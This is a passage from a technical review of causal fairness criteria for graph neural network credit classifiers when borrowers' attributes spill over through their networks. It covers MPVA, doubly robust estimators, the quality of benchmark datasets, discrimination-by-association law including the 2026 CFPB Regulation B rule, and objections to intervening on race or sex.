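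Sherman and Shpitser (2018), in *Identification and Estimation Of Causal Effects from Dependent Data*, give a general algorithm for finding a formula for a causal effect from a diagram. Arrows in the diagram represent causation, and undirected lines represent stable mutual dependence, such as that between friends' activity levels that have settled into an equilibrium. Some variables may be hidden. The algorithm is complete, meaning that within its class of models it finds a formula whenever one exists.

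In the paper's example, users' time online affects which articles they share, and unobserved traits affect both. The effect is still identifiable because time online affects sharing only through activity on the social network, which the analyst observes. A lender could use the same reasoning if the attributes affected default only through recorded incomes and the hidden common cause did not affect incomes directly. This approach would fail in the two-towns example because birthplace affects incomes directly.

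The algorithm also does not allow hidden variables to belong to a set of mutually dependent variables or to directly cause any variable in such a set. For example, if friends' incomes depend on each other, no unrecorded trait may directly affect those incomes.

Sherman and Shpitser tested their approach on the quantity that the global criterion uses, the difference between treating everyone and treating no one. They simulated networks of 400 to 2,000 users with three friends each, where the true effect was about −0.45. The average error never exceeded 0.024. For the more precise of two estimators, the standard deviation of the error fell from 0.052 in the smallest network to 0.026 in the largest. A single network can therefore be enough, at least if the diagram is correct and each person has few friends.

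### A test of violated conditions

Dai and colleagues measured how their estimate of the total effect worsens when their conditions fail. In their second semi-synthetic graph, they added the product $\rho \cdot a \cdot u$ to the process that generates the data, where $\rho$ sets the strength of the violation:

| Strength $\rho$ | Error in the estimated total effect |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0075 |
| 0.5 | 0.0592 |
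| 1 | 0.1142 |

The error grows about fifteenfold. An error of 0.11 would not hide the total effect of 0.688 found on this graph for the classifier trained without a fairness penalty, but it would matter if an auditor wanted to certify a classifier as fair.

However, the test may not violate either condition. If the product enters the equation for the feature, the feature still depends only on $a$ and $u$, as Decomposability requires, and $u$ can still be independent of colour. The adjustment formula would then still be correct, and the growing error would come from the neural network that estimates it. To test Graph Independence directly, one could give nodes with more neighbours a higher average $u$, or let a hidden trait determine both ties and features.

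Each person's original credit-card features are a common cause in these data even when $\rho=0$, but the small error in the first row suggests that this did little harm.

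## Training classifiers to meet the criteria, and the results

The neural network that Dai and colleagues tested in this way can also be used to train fair classifiers. They call it MPVA (Message Passing Variational Autoencoder for Causal Inference). It generates the features people would have if everyone had $s=1$, and the features they would have if everyone had $s=0$. During training, a penalty then pushes the classifier towards equal average outputs on the two sets. MPVA needs the causal diagram in advance and handles one sensitive attribute at a time.

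### How MPVA regenerates features

MPVA has two parts, which are trained one after the other. A message-passing network compresses the sensitive attributes of a node and its neighbours into a summary $\hat{a}$. A small network then predicts the node's features from $\hat{a}$ and from $z$, the other recorded causes of those features, such as age. The message-passing network learns whatever summary helps to predict the features, so it does not need to be given correct summaries.

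The other part is a conditional variational autoencoder. Its encoder turns the features $x$ into a code $v$, and its decoder rebuilds $x$ from $v$, $\hat{a}$ and $z$. Since $\hat{a}$ already gives the decoder the attributes' influence, $v$ only needs to contain the rest, which is the background term.

After training, MPVA generates features in four steps:

1. Compute each node's summary from the actual attributes, and encode its features.
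2. Set the attribute of every node to 1.
3. Compute the summaries again.
4. Decode each node's features from the new summary and the old code.

It then repeats steps 2 to 4 with every attribute set to 0.

The borrower from an earlier example has $s=0$, earns 30 and has two contacts, one of whom has $s=1$. Income is $10 + 10s_i + 30m_i + u_i$, where $m_i$ is the share of contacts with $s=1$. A perfect MPVA would find a summary ($10s_i + 30m_i$) of 15 and a code ($u_i$) of 5. If everyone has $s=1$, the summary becomes 40 and the income is 10 + 40 + 5 = 55. If everyone has $s=0$, the summary becomes 0 and the income is 15. A lender that scores borrowers as 0.20 + 0.01 × income gives 0.75 in the first case and 0.35 in the second, so the total effect is 0.4.

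The method fails if the code contains too much information. If the code were the income of 30, the decoder could return 30 under both interventions without using the summary, and the estimated gap would be zero for any classifier. Variational autoencoders discourage this by adding noise to the code and penalising codes that carry a lot of information. But if that penalty is too strong, the code loses part of the background term.

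When Dai and colleagues simulated influence that travels three steps, the estimates were most accurate and varied least between runs with three message-passing rounds. The difference in variation could help an auditor who does not know how far influence travels. The implementation they describe uses one round, so it covers only direct contacts.

### Turning the gap into a penalty

Write $\tilde{x}_{i,1}$ and $\tilde{x}_{i,0}$ for the features that MPVA generates for node $i$ under the two interventions. The estimated gap of a classifier $h$ is

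$$\hat{G}(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[h(\tilde{x}_{i,1}) - h(\tilde{x}_{i,0})\big].$$

Dai and colleagues train the classifier to minimise its average prediction error plus $\lambda\,\hat{G}(h)$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. They replace yes-or-no decisions with a smooth function because training makes small adjustments to the classifier, which usually don't change any decisions.

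Taken literally, this formula is not a fairness penalty, because a negative gap lowers the total and training would therefore favour the group with $s=0$. Suppose the prediction error of a classifier with gap $g$ is $(g-0.4)^2$, so that the most accurate classifier has a gap of 0.4. Training then ends at these gaps:

| Strength $\lambda$ | Penalty $\lambda g$ | Penalty $\lambda \lvert g\rvert$ | Penalty $\lambda g^2$ |
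|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 1.6 | −0.40 | 0 | 0.15 |

With the signed penalty, only one strength gives a gap of zero, and doubling that strength reverses the bias. Penalising the absolute value gives a gap of zero at any sufficient strength, while penalising the square brings the gap closer to zero without reaching it. The classifiers Dai and colleagues trained all have gaps of less than one percentage point, so their code probably penalises the size of the gap, although careful tuning of $\lambda$ with the signed penalty could give the same result.

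A lender that scores borrowers linearly on income alone can bring the gap to zero only by ignoring income. With more features, it can choose weights that make the features' shifts cancel. If setting everyone's attribute to 1 instead of 0 raises average income by 40 and average rent by 20, a lender that scores borrowers on income minus twice the rent has no gap. A linear classifier with weights $w_k$ has the gap $\sum_k w_k\delta_k$, where $\delta_k$ is the average shift in feature $k$. Requiring this sum to be zero puts only one constraint on the weights, so a lender with many features may lose little accuracy.

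The trained classifier takes only the features as input, so the lender needs people's sensitive attributes to train it but not to use it. A lender that instead subtracts $10s_i + 30m_i$ from each borrower's income needs those attributes for every decision.

### A doubly robust method for own and peer effects

Yang and colleagues trained classifiers for self-fairness and peer-fairness in 2024. Their method uses a neural network with two output heads to estimate $\tau(a,b)$, the average output when a person has the attribute $a$ and a share $b$ of that person's neighbours have $s=1$. The outcome head predicts the output $\mu(a,b,x)$ for someone with covariates $x$. The propensity head predicts $e(a,b \mid x)$, the probability that such a person has the combination $(a,b)$.

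A doubly robust estimate combines the two predictions. In its standard form,

$$\hat{\tau}(a,b) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\mu(a,b,x_i) + \frac{\mathbb{1}\{s_i=a,\ m_i=b\}}{e(a,b \mid x_i)}\big(Y_i - \mu(a,b,x_i)\big)\right],$$

where $Y_i$ is the observed output and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for people who actually have the combination and 0 for everyone else. The second term corrects the outcome head by its errors on those people, and gives more weight to people who were unlikely to have the combination. The estimate is right in large samples if either head is right.

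Suppose half of the borrowers live in an eastern town and half in a western one. With $a=b=1$, the average score would be 0.8 in the east and 0.6 in the west, so $\tau(1,1) = 0.7$. This combination occurs for 60% of eastern borrowers and 10% of western ones. An outcome head that ignores the town learns the average among the borrowers who have it:

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.6}{0.7} \approx 0.771$$

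The estimate of 0.771 is too high because most of those borrowers are eastern. The head's errors are +0.029 in the east and −0.171 in the west. A correct propensity head gives the two towns equal weight, so the correction is (0.029 − 0.171)/2 = −0.071, which lowers the estimate to 0.7. If the propensity head also ignored the town, the errors would cancel and the estimate would stay at 0.771.

Targeted regularisation builds this correction into training. It adds a parameter $\varepsilon$ for each combination, changes the outcome prediction to $\mu + \varepsilon/e$, and penalises the squared error of the changed prediction. At the value of $\varepsilon$ that minimises this penalty, the weighted errors add up to zero, so no further correction is needed. In the example, $\varepsilon \approx -0.012$, which changes the predictions to 0.751 in the east and 0.649 in the west. Neither prediction is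 correct, but their average is 0.7.

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Doubly Robust Causal Effect Estimation under Networked Interference via Targeted Learning*, propose a doubly robust estimator for networks. They point out that fitting only one of the two models with a neural network can still give biased results. Double robustness does not protect against a hidden common cause or a wrong exposure mapping. Rare combinations also make the estimate unstable, because a person whose combination had a probability of 1% gets a weight of 100.

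Penalizing the variance of $\tau(a,b)$ across combinations can then make the classifier fair, since the variance is zero only if all the averages are equal. In the running example, the averages with none or all of the neighbours at $s=1$ are 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, and their variance is 0.025. Own and peer effects can cancel in the global gap but not in this penalty. For example, a lender with an own effect of 0.07 and a peer effect of −0.07 has a total effect of zero but a positive variance.

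Yang and colleagues evaluated their classifiers on three datasets, using a measure based on matching, which compares the outputs of similar people whose own or neighbours' attributes differ. Its positive and negative terms can cancel, so the measure can be low even when the effects on individuals are large. An example is the lender in the star network that adds 0.3 to the hub's score and subtracts 0.1 from the score of each of the three leaves when they have $s=1$. With perfect matches, the signed differences add up to zero, while the average absolute difference is 0.15.

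### Results when the true effect is known

Only simulated data allow a direct check of MPVA. For their two semi-synthetic graphs, Dai and colleagues started from real credit-card records $O$ and drew each person's sensitive attribute with a probability that depends on that person's record. A graph neural network with random weights, $g$, then supplied the spillover:

$$x_i = g(\mathbf{s}_i) + O_i + \xi_i$$

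Here $\mathbf{s}_i$ contains the attributes of node $i$ and its neighbours, and $\xi_i$ is random noise. A fixed classifier computed each label from $x_i$, which helps to explain why a trained classifier can predict about 97% of the labels. These are the results for four ways of training, with the true total effect on positive predictions in percentage points:

| Penalty during training | Accuracy, first graph | True effect, first graph | Accuracy, second graph | True effect, second graph |
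|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 19.6 | 97.2% | 68.8 |
| Parity gap | 87.4% | 42.2 | 88.3% | 18.7 |
| Causal gap for independent people | 90.2% | 19.0 | 90.9% | 69.8 |
| MPVA's estimated gap | 92.6% | 0.1 | 94.9% | 0.7 |

Each penalty reduced the measure it targeted to less than one percentage point, but only MPVA's penalty removed the total effect. The independent-sample causal penalty left the total effect almost unchanged. The parity penalty more than doubled it on the first graph but reduced it on the second.

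A parity penalty can increase the size of the total effect because the observed difference is $\alpha + \beta r$, where $\alpha$ is the own effect, $\beta$ the peer effect and $r$ the homophily gap. Suppose $\alpha = 0.2$, $\beta = -0.1$ and $r = 0.36$, so the total effect, $\alpha + \beta$, is 0.1. Training could bring the observed difference to zero by lowering $\beta$ to about −0.56, but the total effect would then be about −0.36.

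The test favours MPVA in some respects. A message-passing network generates the spillover, MPVA uses the same kind of network to learn it, and the noise is independent of people's positions. The results show that the method works under conditions close to its assumptions. Nobody knows whether spillover between real borrowers resembles the output of a random network.

The classifier on the second graph also lost only about two points of accuracy while its total effect fell by 68 points. That may mean the penalty is efficient, but a flexible classifier can also reduce the gap without changing any real decision. Suppose half of every borrower's contacts have $s=1$, income follows the equation above with a background term of +5 or −5, and the lender approves anyone who earns at least 30:

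| Situation | Possible incomes | Approved at 30 or more | Approved if the lender also accepts incomes below 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real borrowers with $s=0$ | 20, 30 | 50% | 50% |
| Real borrowers with $s=1$ | 30, 40 | 100% | 100% |
| Everyone has $s=0$ | 5, 15 | 0% | 100% |
| Everyone has $s=1$ | 45, 55 | 100% | 100% |

Accepting people with incomes below 17 reduces the total effect from 100 points to zero. No real borrower earns so little, so accuracy stays the same, and the difference between the two real groups remains. An auditor can't tell from accuracy and the global gap whether a trained classifier does something similar, but could check by estimating the own effect on the actual network, or by measuring approval rates when a random half of the people have $s=1$.

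### Results on real clients

Dai and colleagues also trained classifiers on the real credit-card and German bank data. The task is to predict default in the first and good or bad credit risk in the second. These are some of the results, with accuracy in per cent and the gaps in percentage points:

| Method | Credit: accuracy | Credit: parity gap | Credit: estimated total effect | German: accuracy | German: parity gap | German: estimated total effect |
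|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GCN | 81.9 | 2.0 | 7.1 | 97.6 | 7.7 | 60.8 |
| GCN with parity penalty | 79.9 | 0.6 | 5.4 | 96.1 | 0.5 | 26.6 |
| FairGNN | 79.3 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 81.8 | 0.5 | 82.6 |
| NIFTY | 79.3 | 5.4 | 9.8 | 81.1 | 9.8 | 99.9 |
| GEAR | 80.8 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 97.2 | 6.9 | 36.7 |
| MPVA | 80.5 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 92.8 | 11.4 | 0.3 |

MPVA has by far the lowest estimated total effect on both datasets. On the German data, its parity gap is 11.4 points, compared with 7.7 for the plain GCN, although MPVA's gap varied by 3.3 points between runs. The gap can rise because a classifier with no total effect has $\beta = -\alpha$, which leaves an observed difference of $\alpha(1-r)$. Removing the total effect could therefore make it harder for a bank to meet a rule on approval rates.

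The main weakness is that MPVA supplies both the penalty and the final measurement. A value near zero shows that training minimised MPVA's estimate, but it is evidence of a small true effect only if that estimate is accurate, which nobody can check on real data.

On the semi-synthetic graphs, the estimates were within 2.5 percentage points of the truth. The classifier trained on the second graph had an estimated effect of 0.2 points and a true effect of 0.7. An error of that size would not matter, but the earlier test with an added product term produced an error of 11 points, which on the credit data would exceed the estimated difference between MPVA and the plain GCN. A more convincing evaluation would measure the finished classifiers with a different causal model, such as one based on the share of contacts with $s=1$.

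NIFTY's result on the German data is another reason for caution. Its estimated effect of 99.9 points means that nearly every client's predicted label would change, yet the same classifier's parity gap is only 9.8 points. Both figures could be correct, but the estimated effect could also be this large if MPVA generated features unlike those of any real client. The classifier's outputs on such features are weak evidence of how it treats real people.

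A classifier that gives everyone the same prediction satisfies every criterion discussed so far, so its accuracy is a useful baseline. Counts in *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets* (Qian, Mao and colleagues, 2024) show that 77.9% of the credit-card users have the same label. Predicting that label for everyone would therefore be about 78% accurate. The plain GCN is 4.0 points more accurate than this, and MPVA is 2.7 points more accurate. Removing the estimated effect thus eliminated about a third of the GCN's gain over the baseline.

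In the German data, 70% of clients have the same label, and other researchers report accuracies barely above that. Qian and colleagues got 71.5% with a GCN, and *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* (2026) reports about 70% to 72% for several methods. That paper reports that FairGNN had an accuracy of 71.2%, an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 83.18% and a parity gap of zero. A classifier that approved every client and had the same accuracy would have the same F1 score, 2 × 0.712 / 1.712 = 0.8318.

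The 97.6% that Dai and colleagues report is therefore hard to explain as ordinary prediction on the same task. One of the features might reveal the label, for example, or the test set might include clients from the training data. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the German results are weak evidence about how much fairness reduces accuracy.

MPVA at least runs quickly, taking 29 seconds on the credit data, compared with 17 for NIFTY and 82 for FairGNN. GEAR did not finish within an hour in this comparison, although Dai and colleagues report its accuracy and gaps on the same data, presumably from longer runs or different settings.

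### Ties between similar clients

Both real datasets began as tables of clients. Researchers later added ties between similar clients, as *Enhancing Fairness in Autoencoders for Node-Level Graph Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes, and there may be no spillover across these ties.

MPVA can still find some. Suppose a bank has equally many clients with $s=1$ and $s=0$, and offers two kinds of account. The first kind raises a client's balance by 10, and 80% of clients with $s=1$ choose it, compared with 20% of clients with $s=0$. Nobody affects anyone else's account or balance. If everyone had $s=1$, the average balance would be 6 higher than if everyone had $s=0$ (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6).

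Now an analyst links each client to many others with the same kind of account. About 80% of a client's contacts have $s=1$ if the client has the first kind, and about 20% if the client has the second. Balances differ by 10 between the two kinds of account, so a linear model that attributes this difference to the contacts estimates that changing $s$ for all of them has an effect of 10/0.6 ≈ 16.7, almost three times the true total effect of 6. A simple comparison of clients with $s=1$ and $s=0$, which ignores the network, gives the right answer.

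The German results have the same pattern, since MPVA's estimate for the plain GCN is far above the independent-sample causal gap of 7.0 points. The German ties also contain information about sex. The counts of Qian and colleagues imply that about 20% of them join clients of different sexes, compared with the 43% expected if ties were random among 690 people of one sex and 310 of the other. A client's contacts can therefore provide information about the client's own record even if they don't influence it.

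Graph Independence, the condition that a node's position carries no information about its background term, is also doubtful here. Dai and colleagues defend it by saying that the ties come from separate features, but their description of the credit data contradicts this. They build the ties from payment information, then include every feature except sex, education, marriage and age in $x$, the features that MPVA models. Unless they dropped the payment information, it both determines the ties and belongs to $x$. In the German data, they likewise build the ties from credit accounts and leave only sex and two job-related features out of $x$.

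### Better data for comparing methods

Qian and colleagues checked whether the ties in popular datasets help prediction at all. They compared a GCN with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network that reads only a node's own features. These are some of their results, in per cent for accuracy and percentage points for the parity gap:

| Dataset | MLP accuracy | GCN accuracy | MLP parity gap | GCN parity gap |
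|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 71.4 | 71.5 | 7.3 | 36.7 |
| Bail | 88.1 | 84.5 | 0.8 | 7.4 |
| Credit | 76.9 | 73.6 | 2.3 | 11.5 |
| NBA | 67.3 | 72.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Pokec-z | 65.2 | 69.4 | 2.8 | 4.8 |

In the German, bail and credit data, the ties add no useful accuracy and make the parity gap much larger, so a lender could ignore them. The MLP was also fairer and more accurate than NIFTY on the bail and credit data.

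Qian and colleagues go too far in concluding that uninformative ties are the main problem in all six datasets they examined. The GCN was four to five points more accurate than the MLP, which ignores ties, on NBA, a network of basketball players, and on Pokec-z, a social network. NBA's weakness is instead that it contains only 403 players, so if a quarter of them form the test set, a single prediction changes accuracy by about one percentage point.

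Results on datasets with the same name may not be comparable either, because the sensitive attribute can differ. In the credit data, Dai and colleagues use sex, while Qian and colleagues use age. For NBA, Qian and colleagues use nationality, while *Mitigating topology biases in Graph Diffusion via Counterfactual Intervention* (2026) uses race.

The rule for when to stop training can also change the results. Qian and colleagues ran NIFTY on the German data with three rules from earlier work. The rules gave parity gaps of 2.6, 8.2 and 5.6 points, though the first two gave the same accuracy of 69.2%. They propose one rule for all methods. Among the training stages that reach at least 90% of the best validation accuracy, F1 score and AUC (a measure of how well the scores rank people), it selects the one with the smallest sum of parity and equal opportunity gaps. Evaluating the global criterion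 would require a similar rule based on the total effect.

Qian and colleagues also changed the old datasets to make the ties more useful. In the German data, they removed 4,000 ties between clients of the same sex with different labels and added 2,500 ties between clients who share both sex and label. The GCN's accuracy rose from 71.5% to 82.1%. The changed data are a better test of whether a method can use ties without becoming unfair, but the researchers used the labels to decide which ties to change, so the network now includes information taken from the labels that the classifier has to predict.

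Neither this dataset nor their fully synthetic ones can test how well a method handles spillover. In the synthetic data, a person's features depend only on that person's own attribute and label, and the neighbours' attributes affect only which ties exist. Their two Twitter datasets record who follows whom, one among athletes and the other among computer scientists and psychologists. These ties are real, but nobody knows the true effect of a neighbour's race or sex in either dataset.

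Later work has not filled this gap. *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* (2025) adds three new graphs to six existing ones and compares methods under three stopping rules, but it measures fairness by parity and equal opportunity. *Enhancing Fairness in Autoencoders for Node-Level Graph Anomaly Detection* notes that the real datasets allow only such measures. *Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) repeats the concern about ties based on similarity, but *Grad2Fair* (2026) still uses the credit and bail data.

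Researchers could add simulated spillover to a network with genuine ties, such as the Twitter data, as Dai and colleagues added it to credit-card records. They could then vary how far the spillover travels, whether hidden traits affect the ties, and whether own and peer effects have opposite signs. Because they would know the true total effect in each case, they could check which methods still estimate it accurately when the methods' assumptions fail.

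## Is influence from neighbours unfair, and can everyone's attribute be set?

Even an exact measurement of the total effect would not tell a lender whether it ought to remove that effect. The case for removing it rests on three premises:

1. A decision about a person should not depend causally on a sensitive attribute.
2. The attributes of the person's contacts are sensitive too.
3. Contacts' attributes do reach decisions, because they affect the features a classifier reads and because some classifiers aggregate features across ties.

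The conclusion is that the average decision should be the same whether everyone has $s=1$ or everyone has $s=0$.

Dai and colleagues support the last premise by noting that the experiences of friends and family may influence whether a borrower repays. *Fairness Amidst Non-IID Graph Data* (2022), a literature review, adds that credit scoring with social network data has led to discriminatory decisions against some groups.

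If no decision may depend on anyone's attribute, each borrower's output must stay the same under every assignment of attributes. This is stronger than the conclusion, which only requires the average output to be the same under two assignments. So if the premises are true, a nonzero total effect proves that a lender is unfair, but a lender with a total effect of zero can still be unfair, as is the one that scores people relative to their neighbours.

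### When a contact loses a job

One objection is that information about a person's contacts can be relevant. If a man who shares the rent with his sister loses his job, she is more likely to miss a loan payment. A lender that ignores this may give her a loan she can't repay.

The criterion allows the lender to use much of this information, because it restricts only the effect of sensitive attributes. Suppose that part of the peer effect in the running example comes through job losses:

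$$E[\text{score}_i] = 0.45 + 0.1\,s_i + 0.2\,m_i - 0.5\,\ell_i$$

Here $m_i$ is again the share of contacts with $s=1$, and $\ell_i$ is the share of contacts who have lost their jobs. People with $s=0$ lose their jobs with probability 0.3 and people with $s=1$ with probability 0.1. The total effect is still 0.4, and job losses account for 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.1 of it.

The lender can remove this 0.1 and still use job losses by comparing each contact with the average for the contact's group. A contact who loses a job then counts as 0.7 if $s=0$ and as 0.9 if $s=1$. But two borrowers whose only contacts have lost their jobs get different scores if those contacts are in different groups, even if the borrowers face the same trouble with the rent.

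Path-specific fairness would let the lender keep the 0.1. It allows the attribute to affect decisions along paths that someone has judged legitimate and forbids any effect along the others. If job losses are the only legitimate path, the requirement is

$$E\big[\hat{Y}(1, L(0))\big] = E\big[\hat{Y}(0, L(0))\big],$$

where the first argument is everyone's attribute and $L(0)$ stands for the job losses that would occur if everyone had $s=0$. In the example, the left side is 0.45 + 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.6 and the right side is 0.3. The lender therefore has to remove an effect of 0.3.

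Whether job loss should be a permitted path depends on why its rate differs between the groups. If prejudiced employers dismiss people with $s=0$ first, permitting the path penalises the sister for an employer's prejudice against her brother. "Counterfactual Fairness" (2017) objected to this kind of result when the employer's victim was the borrower, and the result seems no fairer when the victim is a relative. However, ignoring the brother's job loss does not make the loan easier to repay.

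Extending path-specific fairness to networks would require changes to the causal diagram, the data and MPVA. In the networked causal diagram, a single double-line arrow from the attribute to the features represents the effects of both a person's own attribute and their contacts' attributes. An auditor who permits the effect of a borrower's own job loss but not her brother's would need a separate arrow for each. The auditor would also need records of the contacts' job losses, including those of contacts who are not customers. MPVA combines the influence of all attributes into one summary, so it would need a separate summary for each path.

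Some paths also run from a person through a neighbour and back. If the sister loses her job because of her race, her brother may have to cover her rent and may then be unable to help with her loan. The path begins with her own attribute but passes through his finances, so the auditor has to decide whether to treat it as an own effect or a peer effect.

Identification is harder too. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl showed in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (2005) that if a permitted and a forbidden path share a variable and then split, even an experiment on the attribute generally cannot determine the effect along one of them. Suppose the brother's job loss affects the borrower through a permitted path, by reducing what he pays towards the rent, and through a forbidden one, by worsening the "location" score that a platform computes from the borrower's neighbours. To separate the two effects,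 the auditor would have to know what would happen if the brother paid rent as though he had kept his job, but the location score changed as though he had lost it. A linear model avoids this by assuming that each path adds a fixed amount. Networks are likely to contain many such splits, because one person's job loss can affect several others.

*Causal Interventions for Fairness*, which lets policies spill over between people, calls the path-specific extension natural but postpones it because the notation becomes cumbersome.

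### Discrimination because of one's associates

Both US and EU law reject the view that a lender must not hold a borrower's own race against her but that her contacts' race doesn't matter in the same way, at least when the decision-maker treats people differently because of their associates' attributes.

In the US, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, forbids lenders to discriminate on a "prohibited basis" such as race, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. Comment 2(z)-1 of its official interpretations extends this to the characteristics of people an applicant associates with. Its examples include the religion of the applicant's business contacts, the national origin of tenants in a building the loan would finance, and the race of people who live near a property offered as collateral.

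The Court of Justice of the European Union reached a similar position in two cases. In *Coleman v Attridge Law* (2008), a legal secretary complained that her employer treated her worse because she cared for her disabled son. The Court held that the ban on direct disability discrimination at work protects employees who are not disabled themselves. In *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015), an electricity company placed its meters six to seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, but at 1.7 metres elsewhere. The Court held that a shopkeeper in the district could rely on the EU's race equality directive even if she was not Roma.

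The shopkeeper's complaint is about a peer effect, because the height of her meter depended on who lived around her. Peer-fairness therefore fits her case better than the global criterion, which could be satisfied if an opposite effect of her own attribute cancelled the peer effect.

The lenders in the running example are a harder case because they fail the global criterion without using anyone's race. In US law, a challenge to a neutral rule of this kind is a disparate-impact claim, which requires a disproportionate effect on a protected group and can fail if the rule has a legitimate rationale. The global criterion makes no exception for a legitimate rationale, although a path-specific version could.

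Regulation B recognised disparate-impact claims until the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed them in a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). The CFPB argues that the Act's text does not mention effects and that the earlier regulation relied only on legislative history. That history includes a statement in a Senate report that courts and agencies may look at the effects of a creditor's practices. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act permits such claims.

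The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The firm considers it unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged the rule in federal court on 29 October, Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, written for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them. It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

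The changes the CFPB lists to Regulation B cover disparate impact, discouraging applicants and special credit programmes, but not applicants' associates. A borrower could therefore still invoke the regulation if a lender scored her lower because of her contacts' race. Unless a court sets the changes aside, she can no longer use it to challenge a lender's neutral use of her contacts' incomes. For a home loan, she may still be able to bring a disparate-impact claim under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court has allowed such claims.

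In the EU, the reasoning in *CHEZ* also covers indirect discrimination, in which a neutral practice puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. A borrower who suffers that disadvantage alongside the group could therefore challenge a neutral formula. For consumer loans, the EU already restricts the use of social network data, which removes the most obvious way for a lender to aggregate contacts' features.

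A lender that tries to meet the criterion by subtracting the attributes' effect from each borrower's income uses race in every decision, which Regulation B generally prohibits. Training with MPVA's penalty reduces the legal risk but may not eliminate it.

### Setting a person's race or sex

All the causal definitions assume that it makes sense to change someone's race or sex and leave other things as they are. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann dispute this in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). A causal diagram with an arrow from sex to, say, choice of occupation treats them as separate things and sex as a cause of the choice. They argue that many such features are instead part of what makes sex the social category it is.

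For example, authority over troops is part of what being a general means, not an effect of it. Nobody can measure the effect of the rank alone by making a soldier a general while leaving the soldier's authority unchanged. If race is partly like this, the 10 units of income that $s=1$ adds in the lender's model are not simply the effect of a separate cause.

The problem may be worse in a network. Where people live, whom they marry and who will go into business with them may all be part of what race is in a given society. To measure the effect of a borrower's own race, an auditor changes the borrower's race but keeps all of the borrower's contacts. If having certain contacts is part of belonging to a race, changing the race while keeping the contacts is contradictory.

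One solution, from Greiner and Rubin's *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (2011), is to consider changing the race a decision-maker perceives a person to be, rather than the person's race itself. Researchers can do this by sending employers identical job applications under different names. This works well for a loan officer, or for customers who avoid a shop because of one partner's race. But the lender's classifier does not perceive anyone's race, and the effect it passes on comes from incomes that depend on years of treatment by many people.

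Sen and Wasow, in *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (2016), suggest dividing race into components, some of which a policy could change. Suppose hiring practices account for 6 of the 10 units of income and better-funded schools for the other 4. If each unit adds 0.01 points to the score, giving everyone the better hiring treatment instead of the worse one raises the average score by 0.06, and doing the same with schools raises it by 0.04. Both figures have a clear meaning even if "the effect of race" does not. However, the auditor must measure each component separately, and the effects may not sum to the total if the components interact.

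Judea Pearl defends the usual approach more directly in *On the Interpretation of do(x)* (2019). He argues that an intervention can have a clear meaning even if nobody could carry it out, because a model's equations define it and data can test their other implications. This answers critics who object only that race is impossible to manipulate, but it is less effective against Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who doubt that race and its supposed effects belong in separate equations.

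The objection is stronger for some attributes than for others. The prohibited bases in Regulation B also include receiving income from public assistance, which a government can start or stop paying, so an intervention on that attribute can actually happen. For race and sex, Sen and Wasow's proposal seems the most useful, because it requires the auditor to specify which treatment would change.

### A society with only one group

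The global criterion raises a further problem because it sets everyone's attribute to the same value, which leaves a society with no minority. People might then form different ties, as in the business club example, and the mechanisms that produce incomes might also change.

Suppose a town has 100 workers, half of them with $s=1$, and 50 good jobs. A good job pays 50 and any other job pays 30. Employers hire people with $s=1$ first, so those workers hold all the good jobs. An analyst fits the equation income = 30 + 20$s$, which matches the data perfectly. If a lender's score rises by 0.01 per unit of income, the estimated total effect of $s$ on the score is 0.20.

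But if everyone in the town had $s=1$, employers would have nobody to prefer. Half of the workers would get good jobs, and the average income would be 40. The same would be true if everyone had $s=0$. The true total effect is therefore zero, and the lender passes, even though discrimination determines who gets each good job in the real town.

A defender of the criterion can reply that the intervention only probes a fitted model. It is meant to show how strongly the classifier responds to the advantages that currently go with the attribute, not to predict life in a society with one group. On this reading, 0.20 is the relevant answer in the town, and it is more useful than the literal answer because it shows that the lender rewards a discriminatory advantage.

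This reply conflicts with the identification results and the tests on simulated data, which treat the total effect as a fact about the world that an estimate can get right or wrong. If the criterion only probes a fitted model, the answer depends on which model the analyst chose. Another analyst could include competition for jobs, fit the town's data equally well and report an effect of zero. No data from a mixed town can show how incomes would arise in a town with only one group, so a lender could choose whichever model favours it.

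A fitted model also reproduces errors in its data. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) studied common parity measures for independent individuals and found that small biases in the data can make them uninformative. Every benchmark dataset they examined had at least one of three kinds of bias, and 61% had all three. In one of their examples, a bank charges one group higher interest rates, so that group defaults more often, and a model fitted to the bank's records may attribute the defaults to the customers. Their results do not cover networks or the total effect, but an auditor who probes a fitted model faces the same risk. They propose stating how large the bias might be and calculating the range of values the fairness measure could then take. An auditor could similarly report the total effect under several plausible models.

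Fawkes and colleagues also argue that practitioners should justify the population in which they measure fairness. For example, a firm may treat its applicants equally only because women have learned not to apply. The global criterion measures fairness in two populations that do not exist, so it needs a particularly good justification.

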